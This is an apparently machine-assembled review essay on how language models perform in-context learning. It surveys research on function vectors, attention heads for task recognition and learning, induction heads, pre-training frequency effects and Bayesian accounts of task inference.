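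Combining vectors gives equally mixed results. Todd and colleagues took the vector for repeating the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for repeating the first item. The combined vector should make the model name the capital of the last item. With this vector, GPT-J was correct 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations of the task. When they used the same method for translating the last item into French, accuracy was 6%, compared with 45% from demonstrations.

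Function vectors don't work equally well in all newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) applies them to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and reports that they failed to make Gemma 3 perform tasks without demonstrations. Gemma 3 might store tasks differently, or the method might have picked the wrong attention heads.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. If so, the vector would be more like a single example that combines the demonstrations than a label for the task. The model would still have to recognise the task from that example, so the vector would belong to an earlier stage of recognition than the term "task vector" suggests.

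### Heads for recognition and heads for learning

Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning by changing the labels in the prompt. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for attention heads responsible for each.

Their method relies on how a transformer picks its next token. Every token has a vector w, and the model scores the token by multiplying w with the final hidden state. In sentiment classification, the vectors for "positive" and "negative" define a plane. Yang and colleagues give each head two scores based on its output a:

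recognition score = length of the part of a that lies in the plane,

learning score = a · (w_correct − w_wrong) / recognition score.

For example, suppose the two label vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and "positive" is the correct label. A head that adds 3 to the scores of both labels has a recognition score of about 4.2 and a learning score of zero. A head that adds 1 to "positive" and nothing to "negative" has a recognition score of 1 and a learning score of 1. With more than two labels, the learning score averages over the incorrect labels.

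Yang and colleagues then ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind in Llama 3 8B, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. They measured accuracy and the share of answers that were one of the permitted labels. Without the recognition heads, this share fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy also fell sharply, since an answer outside the label set can't be right. Without the learning heads, the share fell by only about 10%, while accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still usually answered with a permitted label, but it chose the wrong one more often.

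The behavioural tests could not separate these failures as clearly. Scrambling the labels removes the correct pairing but also gives the model false evidence, whereas here the prompt stays the same. We can also sort the errors by the share of outputs that are permitted labels, much as Reynolds and McDonell wanted to sort translation errors.

Yang and colleagues chose the recognition heads because their outputs point towards the labels, so removing them should make the labels less likely. Because this effect is partly built into the method, their follow-up tests are more informative. In one, they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts but kept the labels, which left nothing sensible to learn. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads still greatly harmed performance. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such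 as 0 and 1, the pattern reversed.

That reversal is hard to reconcile with their finding that recognition heads overlap more between datasets than learning heads do. If the same heads identify the permitted answers in many tasks, one would expect them to matter for 0 and 1 too.

Some of the "learning" heads may apply a task that the model has already recognised. Yang and colleagues identified these heads using ordinary labels, which a model can often assign from its prior, and found that they attend mostly to the new input. The model needs a head that detects that a review is favourable whether the right answer is "positive" or 1, and whether it learned the label mapping in pre-training or from the prompt. The experiment does clearly separate finding the permitted answers from choosing among them. Finding the permitted answers is a narrower idea of recognition than Pan and colleagues' definition,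 under which a model can also use its prior to choose the answer.

Yang and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to zero-shot prompts, in the same way as function vectors. In classification, the outputs of recognition heads raised accuracy to about the few-shot level, and those of learning heads helped less. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, which has no list of permitted answers, the learning heads' outputs worked better.

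### Are copying heads responsible?

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely to come next. After "Mr Dursley … Mr", for example, it makes "Dursley" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) first argued that these heads drive in-context learning, with evidence mainly from very small models.

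In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that make up function vectors. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and 19 language tasks with ten demonstrations each. Removing either kind of head lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, but heads that score highly as one kind also tend to score fairly highly as the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test without removing any head that scored in the top 2% as the other kind. In models with over a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

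Yang and colleagues found that removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. The two groups overlap considerably, so the damage in both cases may come from the heads they share.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for raising the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts, the kind also used in the test, but selected induction heads for their attention pattern on repeated random tokens. They used separate tasks to select and test the heads, which rules out simple overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage.

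They trace most of the disagreement with earlier work to how the studies measured in-context learning. The earlier work defined it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. Long texts contain many repeated names and phrases, so it makes sense that copying helps there. Copying can't answer a few-shot question about the opposite of a new word, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

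The two kinds of head may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps models learn to represent tasks. This could be tested by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

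### Competition during pre-training

If heads change their role during training, one ability might grow at the expense of another. Wang and colleagues followed task recognition and task learning through pre-training and reported that the two compete. They measured recognition as accuracy with random labels and learning as accuracy with symbols as labels, using 16 datasets, 16 demonstrations per prompt and 16 saved versions of each model.

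They count competition between two successive versions when one accuracy rises by more than a point and the other falls by more than a point. Its intensity is

size of the fall / size of the rise.

If recognition drops by 3 points while learning gains 2, the intensity is 1.5. Across ten models with 410 million to 65 billion weights, average intensity correlated at −0.714 with final few-shot accuracy, so models with less competition tended to be better at in-context learning. Within the Pythia family, larger models generally had less competition. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more neurons to share between the two abilities, but they did not examine individual neurons or heads.

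Model size could account for much of that correlation, since larger models tend to be more accurate for other reasons. The frequency of competition isn't convincing evidence either, because two scores that rise and fall independently will move in opposite directions about half the time. Wang and colleagues found competition in 12.5% to 62.5% of intervals when they varied the number of saved versions of three models. For Pythia 6.9B, the share rose from 12.5% with eight versions to 53% with 32.

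A more basic difficulty is that random labels do more harm to a model that is better at learning from input-label pairs, so improvement in this ability alone could be mistaken for competition between two abilities.

Wang and colleagues also took a weighted average of the predictions of two saved versions of Pythia 1B, the one that did best with random labels and the one that did best with symbols. This combination scored 56.25%, compared with 44.55% for the ordinary Pythia 1B and 52.77% for Pythia 12B. They chose the versions and weights using validation data, an advantage that the single models lacked. Even so, the size of the gain suggests that the two versions make quite different mistakes, which would be expected if recognition and learning are at least partly separate.

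### Copying from the context

A model can also give a right answer by repeating something in the prompt, without recognising a task or learning a rule. In ordinary text, this copying can make up for a lack of training data. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) compared the predictions of OLMo 2 1B with those of the 13-billion-weight version, which they used in place of the true probabilities. They mainly found that a next token is harder to predict well when many continuations are plausible, but they also found a group of apparently rare contexts in which the small model's predictions nearly matched the large one's.

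For 61% of these predictions, the preceding token had occurred earlier in the same passage with the same continuation, compared with 11.2% elsewhere in the texts. For example, "Troilus" occurs early in a speech from *Troilus and Cressida*, so when "Tro" appears later, the model can predict "il" by copying. When the two preceding tokens had to match instead of just one, the figures were 33% and 3.4%.

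Part of the difference arises because tokens recur more often in the rare contexts. The preceding token had occurred before in 74% of them, compared with 47% of the others. When it had, the earlier continuation was also more likely to be right in the rare contexts, at about 82% compared with 24%.

These counts show that copying would have worked, but they don't show that the model copied. Removing the earlier occurrence and checking whether the prediction gets worse would show whether it did. How rare the contexts were is also uncertain. Zucchet and colleagues estimated frequency by counting similar hidden states in a sample of 100,000 passages, a method they found unreliable for rare contexts. Several of their printed examples come from the Bible and Shakespeare, which the full training data surely contains many times.

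Still, a model could plausibly handle a rare name by copying it from earlier in the text, which would weaken the link between accuracy and term frequency. Copying would help much less with Razeghi and colleagues' arithmetic questions, because a product such as 414 would seldom appear in the demonstrations.

Classification is different, because every permitted label is in the prompt. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, studied when models copy a label instead of using what they know. To detect recognition, they translated the hidden state of a label into a ranking of words at each layer, and looked for a word that describes the task. Their measure is

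max over layers of 1 / (rank of the task word).

In a prompt that paired countries with capitals, "capital" reached first place at layer 17, so the measure was 1. Replacing the capitals with "foo" and "bar" reduced the measure to zero.

They then included the test question itself among the demonstrations, with a wrong label. On tasks that the models did not recognise by this measure, such as sorting questions by type, they usually copied the wrong label, and larger models did so more often. If no demonstration resembled the question, the models tended to give the label of the first demonstration. On recognised tasks, the wrong label also lowered accuracy, but larger models were more likely to stick to what they had learned in pre-training.

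The measure may miss some recognised tasks, because a model can evidently represent a task without ranking its name highly. When Todd and colleagues decoded their English-to-French function vector into words, they got nonsense, yet the vector made the model translate correctly 44.7% of the time.

### How the model works out the answer

None of these experiments explains how a model carries out the task it has recognised. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the vector forms or how the model uses it. They also leave open whether their results extend to arithmetic.

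*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) gives the most detailed account of the calculation itself. It covers GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two Llama 3 models on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which both numbers and the answer are single tokens. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the layers produce the answer.

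In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the model's performance on each arithmetic operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even or falls within a certain range. An answer such as 158 becomes the most probable because many neurons each make it slightly more likely, though none identifies it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

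The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this sort. To test whether the patterns matter, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several of the heuristics that apply to a given problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number for heuristics that don't apply.

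A bag of heuristics differs from both a memorised times table and the written method that children learn. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 applies to thousands of subtractions, including ones the model has never seen, but the combined rules are not guaranteed to give the right answer. When Llama 3 8B made a mistake, plenty of neurons matched the problem, but on average their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker than for problems it got right.

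This helps to explain how GPT-J could recognise multiplication yet be much better at it with some numbers than others. It also suggests why a weak signal from the "#" demonstrations might have been enough for some additions but not others, since the heuristics favour some answers more strongly. One could test this by extracting a function vector from GPT-J's ordinary addition prompts and inserting it into the "#" prompts. If a weak signal is the problem, accuracy should rise most on sums with rare numbers.

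Nikankin and colleagues did not count how often numbers occur in the training data, so they can't say whether common numbers have stronger heuristics. They also left out demonstrations to isolate the calculation from everything else in the prompt. Their account covers answers given in one step by models that store several digits in one token. They warn that a model that processes one digit at a time might calculate differently.

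## Read the results together in one statistical account

Recognition, learning and term frequency may be compatible explanations, because a model could combine all three in one calculation. It would start from how common each task was in pre-training, adjust for how well each task fits the demonstrations, and then answer with whatever skill it has at the tasks that remain likely.

### A mixture of hidden concepts

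The best-known version of this idea comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They begin with ordinary text. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that infers early on that a text is a biography will predict the rest of it better. Xie and colleagues call this sort of hidden property a concept. In their simplified picture of pre-training data, every document has one concept, drawn at random, which sets the probabilities of what follows what. (Technically, each concept is a hidden Markov model.)

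A prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" makes a strange document, because biographies don't jump from person to person. But each line still goes from a name to a nationality, so the model can infer the concept and continue with "Polish". Bayes' rule describes the inference:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task).

P(task) is the prior, which here reflects how common the task was in pre-training. P(examples | task) is the likelihood, meaning how probable these demonstrations would be if that were the task. Their product, divided by the total over all tasks, gives the posterior, the probability of the task given the demonstrations. The model's answer is then a weighted average over tasks:

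P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, input) × P(task | examples).

A model needn't carry out these steps explicitly. If it predicted its training text perfectly, its outputs would match the result anyway.

The likelihood covers the inputs as well as the labels, so film reviews can still point to sentiment classification when their labels are random.

Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the model's most probable answer becomes the correct one. The proof assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the training data. It also assumes that the separator between demonstrations is not much more typical of one concept than another, that the demonstrations start in a fairly natural way, and that nothing in the prompt is impossible under the right concept. Finally, the right concept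 must be distinguishable from every rival:

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim.

Here k is the number of tokens in a demonstration, and KLⱼ measures how differently the two concepts predict the j-th token. The terms on the right measure the confusion caused by unnatural jumps between demonstrations. Longer demonstrations add terms on the left, which makes the concept easier to identify.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations. A 4-layer transformer scored 60.2%, a 16-layer one 84.7%, and an LSTM, an older type of network, 95.8% in the version with 50 different tokens, given 64 demonstrations of ten tokens each. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, and when it had every possible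 transition between tokens but no concepts.

In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were missing from the training data. So GINC shows task recognition, which the theory covers, without any task learning. But the training data contained only five concepts, so training put little pressure on the models to develop anything more general.

### How many demonstrations a rare task needs

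Suppose that "#" stands for multiplication in a prompt, and that a weak model's prior favours addition by 100 to 1. Suppose also that each demonstration is three times as probable under multiplication as under addition. (For a model that is good at arithmetic, the ratio would be enormous, since 24 and 42 can't add up to 1008.) After n demonstrations, the odds in favour of multiplication are

3ⁿ / 100.

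That is 81 to 100 after four demonstrations and 243 to 100 after five, so the fifth demonstration makes multiplication the more probable task. In general, the rare task wins once

n > log(prior ratio) / log(likelihood ratio).

With a prior ratio of 10,000 to 1, the model would need nine demonstrations, less than twice as many as with a ratio of 100 to 1. Weaker evidence would increase the number. If each demonstration were only 1.2 times as probable under multiplication as under the other task, the model would need 26 demonstrations even with the 100 to 1 ratio. If the demonstrations fitted both tasks equally well, no number would be enough.

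Now suppose that term frequency affects accuracy, so that when the model multiplies, it is right 95% of the time for the most frequent tenth of numbers and 20% for the least frequent tenth. Suppose also that the model samples answers according to their probabilities, and that adding never gives the right answer.

| Demonstrations | Probability of multiplication | Accuracy, common numbers | Accuracy, rare numbers | Performance gap |
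|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 7.8% | 1.7% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 9.0% | 33.6 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 67.3% | 14.2% | 53.1 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 93.6% | 19.7% | 73.9 |

With eight demonstrations, the model has almost certainly identified the task, and the gap is 74 points, close to GPT-J's gap in ordinary multiplication. Better recognition alone increased the gap a hundredfold, with no change in how well the model multiplies each number.

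This simple version can't explain the gap in GPT-J's results on hidden addition, which was far larger than recognition and ordinary skill would predict. It can explain the gap if the model always gives its most probable answer. Suppose that the "#" demonstrations leave a probability of 0.45 for addition and 0.55 for copying a number from the prompt, and that copying gives its most likely number a probability of 0.6. That number then has an overall probability of 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33. For a familiar sum, where addition gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, the right answer has an overall probability of 0.43, so the model gives it. For a less familiar sum, where addition gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the overall probability is only 0.27, so the model gives the copied number instead. With the word "plus", addition has nearly all the probability, so the model gets both sums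 right. I chose these numbers to produce this result, and nobody has measured them in GPT-J.

### Retrieving a task and learning a new one

A fixed list of concepts leaves no room for new tasks. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, replaced the list with groups of similar tasks. Each task in their model is a linear function, and the functions in a group are scattered around a centre. Demonstrations change the probability of each group, which Lin and Lee call re-weighting, and move the centres towards the function in the prompt, which they call shifting.

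In the simplest case, the function is y = wx with a single slope w, and every input is 1 or −1. After k demonstrations, a group's centre moves to

new centre = (old centre + kδ × true slope) / (1 + kδ),

where δ is the variance of slopes within the group divided by the variance of the noise in the answers. For example, suppose the nearest group has its centre at 1, the true slope is 0.6, and δ is 0.05. The centre moves to 0.96 after two demonstrations, 0.8 after twenty and 0.67 after a hundred. Re-weighting can pick out the right group much sooner. With few demonstrations, the model therefore mostly retrieves a known task, and with many it learns the new one.

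Both effects come from the same use of Bayes' rule. On this view, task recognition and task learning differ in degree, depending on how close the new task is to tasks that were common in pre-training. Even a "learned" task must have had a nonzero prior probability.

Lin and Lee use the model to explain why a few demonstrations can make performance worse. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. If the inputs resemble those of another task, a language model may retrieve the wrong task after the first demonstrations and correct the mistake only after later ones. For example, Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. Instead of translating the second question, GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that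 bananas are yellow.

Xie and colleagues also found cases in GINC where a few demonstrations gave worse results than none, and suggested that the unfamiliar layout of the prompt was distracting. The LAMBADA scores fit either explanation, and would also fit the semantic contamination that Reynolds and McDonell saw in translation.

GPT-4's results on an altered form of addition are a clearer case of retrieval followed by learning. The demonstrations followed the altered rule, and Lin and Lee scored GPT-4's answers against both that rule and ordinary addition.

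| Demonstrations | Errors by ordinary addition | Errors by the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

Two demonstrations with the wrong sums made GPT-4 much better at ordinary addition. By sixteen, it was mostly following the altered rule.

### How the pre-training distribution affects task selection

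Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, extended this analysis to a much wider class of tasks. They prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor given T examples, the average error in identifying the task is at most

C × log(1 / π(task)) / T,

plus terms that hardly depend on the prior. C is a constant, and π(task) is the prior density of the true task. The logarithm plays the same part as in the "#" example, so a much rarer task needs only moderately more examples. If the prior is zero, however, the error no longer disappears as examples are added. This could easily happen in a small model, since Huang and colleagues found that small models can fail to retain rare tasks at all.

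The bound also depends on the shape of the prior. A heavy-tailed prior gives more probability to unusual tasks. For a task at distance 10 from the centre, the error is roughly proportional to 9/T under one heavy-tailed prior and to 100/T under a normal distribution. However, a model needs more training tasks to generalise well from a heavy-tailed distribution.

Azizian and Hasan tested this by training transformers on linear regression, with priors of equal variance but different tails. With unlimited training tasks, normal priors did best on test tasks near the centre and heavy-tailed priors on distant ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage. The theory also implies that a model needs more training tasks when each data point depends strongly on earlier ones. In a test with random processes, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error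 for strongly dependent data but hardly changed it for weakly dependent data.

These experiments all used numerical tasks. A corpus with many different rare tasks would plausibly also help a language model handle unusual prompts, but nobody can write down the prior over the tasks that occur in ordinary text.

### Fitting the account to a language model

Bigelow and colleagues fitted a Bayesian formula to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, mainly in their persona experiments. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden state to push it towards or away from the persona, much like adding a function vector. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

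log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations and m is the steering strength. Steering acts like a change in the prior, so it should shift the number of demonstrations at which the model switches to the persona.

The formula predicted the model's average probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98, and the switching points, with a correlation of 0.97. The method gave similar results when the demonstrations used permuted sentiment labels. These are strong results, but Bigelow and colleagues estimated all four constants (a, b, γ and α), including the prior, from the model's behaviour. Predicting the probabilities at an omitted steering strength from those on either side is also much easier than predicting the curve for a new persona.

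The exponent α departs from Bayes' rule as used above, where each independent demonstration multiplies the odds by the same amount and α would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues included it because earlier work had found that later demonstrations count for less. With α at 0.5, the 100-to-1 example would need 18 demonstrations instead of five.

### Common and rare ciphers

So far, the prior has been about tasks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that because language models learn by predicting text, their accuracy should depend on the probability of the task, of the correct output and, less strongly, of the input. They expected this even for tasks with a single right answer, where probability ought not to matter.

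McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, because 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. They told GPT-4 which shift to undo and gave it one demonstration. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with all the remaining shifts.

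The difficulty of the task itself can't explain why GPT-4 does so much worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 1 or 3. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, since 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text they searched, but GPT-4 didn't do best on it. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from that web text.

They found the same effect in other pairs of tasks.

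| Common task | Rarer task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76%, 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33%, 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80%, 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | Sort them in descending order | 82%, 80% |

The last pair serves as a control, because people mention the two orders about equally often.

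GPT-4 probably identified the task when the shift was 2, since the prompt specified the shift and gave an example, but failed because it had had too little training on that task. A low prior for the task is therefore a poor explanation of the failure. In the equation for the model's answer, task frequency affects both how much evidence the model needs to identify the task and how well it then performs it.

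The effect of output probability follows from another use of Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model has learned the cipher perfectly, only one output is compatible with the input, and P(output) makes no difference. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, it will favor sentences that are common in ordinary text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of scrambled ones. When the correct text was "building a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl". With a shift of 10, which it had barely learned, it once produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Input probability had a weaker effect, as expected. When GPT-4 encoded text with a shift of 13, it scored 21% on ordinary sentences and 11% on improbable ones.

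The study also includes a counting test that separates the frequency of a number from its size, which the GPT-J experiment couldn't do. McCoy and colleagues chose numbers at least twice as frequent as each of their close neighbours, such as 30 compared with 29, and asked the models to count the items in lists of those lengths. Accuracy was much higher when the answer was the common number. This could come from guessing rather than better counting, because a model that guesses 30 whenever a list has about 30 items will be right more often when the true answer is 30.

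### Reasoning models

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on some of the same tasks. Output probability still affected accuracy. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared in o1. For example, it scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters. Accuracy that high leaves almost no room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them alphabetically much better than in reverse. When the sentences in the cipher task were less probable, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare versions of the cipher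 and letter-joining tasks, even where accuracy was equal. Rare tasks may therefore require more reasoning from a model before they reduce its accuracy.

More explicit instructions can also partly make up for limited exposure to a task in pre-training. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) generates prompts that spell out a strategy for a task. These prompts improved accuracy more on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because they explained how to handle shifts that go past the end of the alphabet. The gains were inconsistent. With a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, but GPT-4o got worse.

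### The problem of freely chosen priors

The main objection to this account is that it can fit almost any result, because the model's prior for a task can be estimated from the same behaviour the prior is supposed to explain. If random labels do little harm, one can infer that the prior was strong, and if they do a lot of harm, that it was weak.

One way to test whether a model is Bayesian is to train it on data with a known prior, so that researchers can calculate the correct Bayesian predictions beforehand. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) did this with small transformers and measured a gap below 0.01 between the transformer's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones on 1,000 test prompts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also specifies the prior in full, but warns that a good average score doesn't prove that a model is Bayesian, so it also checks whether the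 same calculation predicts how the model responds to controlled changes.

Knowing the prior doesn't always tell us whether a model is Bayesian. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), transformers trained on up to about 64 regression tasks behaved like Bayesian predictors whose prior contained only those tasks, and they couldn't solve new ones. Transformers trained on many more tasks did not match such a predictor, and they did solve new tasks. They may not have been Bayesian, or they may have learned a broader prior than their training data strictly justified.

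*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports something like the second reading. It models a transformer as a blend of two Bayesian predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises, and lets the balance between them change during training. The blend matched the transformers' behaviour almost perfectly, but blending also gives the theory another way to fit the data.

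In an existing language model, the prior has to be measured separately. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, so any preference had to come from the model. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because of Caesar's cipher, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. Some of this may reflect a general preference for certain numbers, which researchers could check by asking the same question about something other than ciphers. The next step would be to predict from the measured priors how many demonstrations each shift needs, and then test those predictions.

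Some predictions don't require an exact prior. Lin and Lee predicted that random labels would eventually increase errors, because a model given enough demonstrations will start to fit the labels themselves. This contradicted the results of Min and colleagues, who had used up to 32 demonstrations. When Lin and Lee tested newer models with longer prompts, errors did rise. Errors with correct labels eventually rose too, though only with many more demonstrations, so long prompts may cause some of the increase by themselves. McCoy and colleagues also correctly predicted the task and output effects in GPT-4 from how language models are trained.

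Other predictions that hold for any prior have failed. If the demonstrations are independent, their likelihoods multiply, so their order shouldn't matter. But Kossen and colleagues found that language models favour the label mapping that came last, and in GINC, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a more formal test called the martingale property. Suppose a model predicts the next observation d in a dataset D, and someone adds that prediction to the prompt as if it were real. A made-up observation contains no new information, so the model's probabilities should stay the same on average:

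P(y | D) = Σ P(d | D) × P(y | D, d).

Falck and colleagues found that language models violate this property, and that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as it should. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the models they tested, but an approximate version could still help predict average behaviour, which Bigelow and colleagues fitted, because errors in individual predictions can cancel out in an average.
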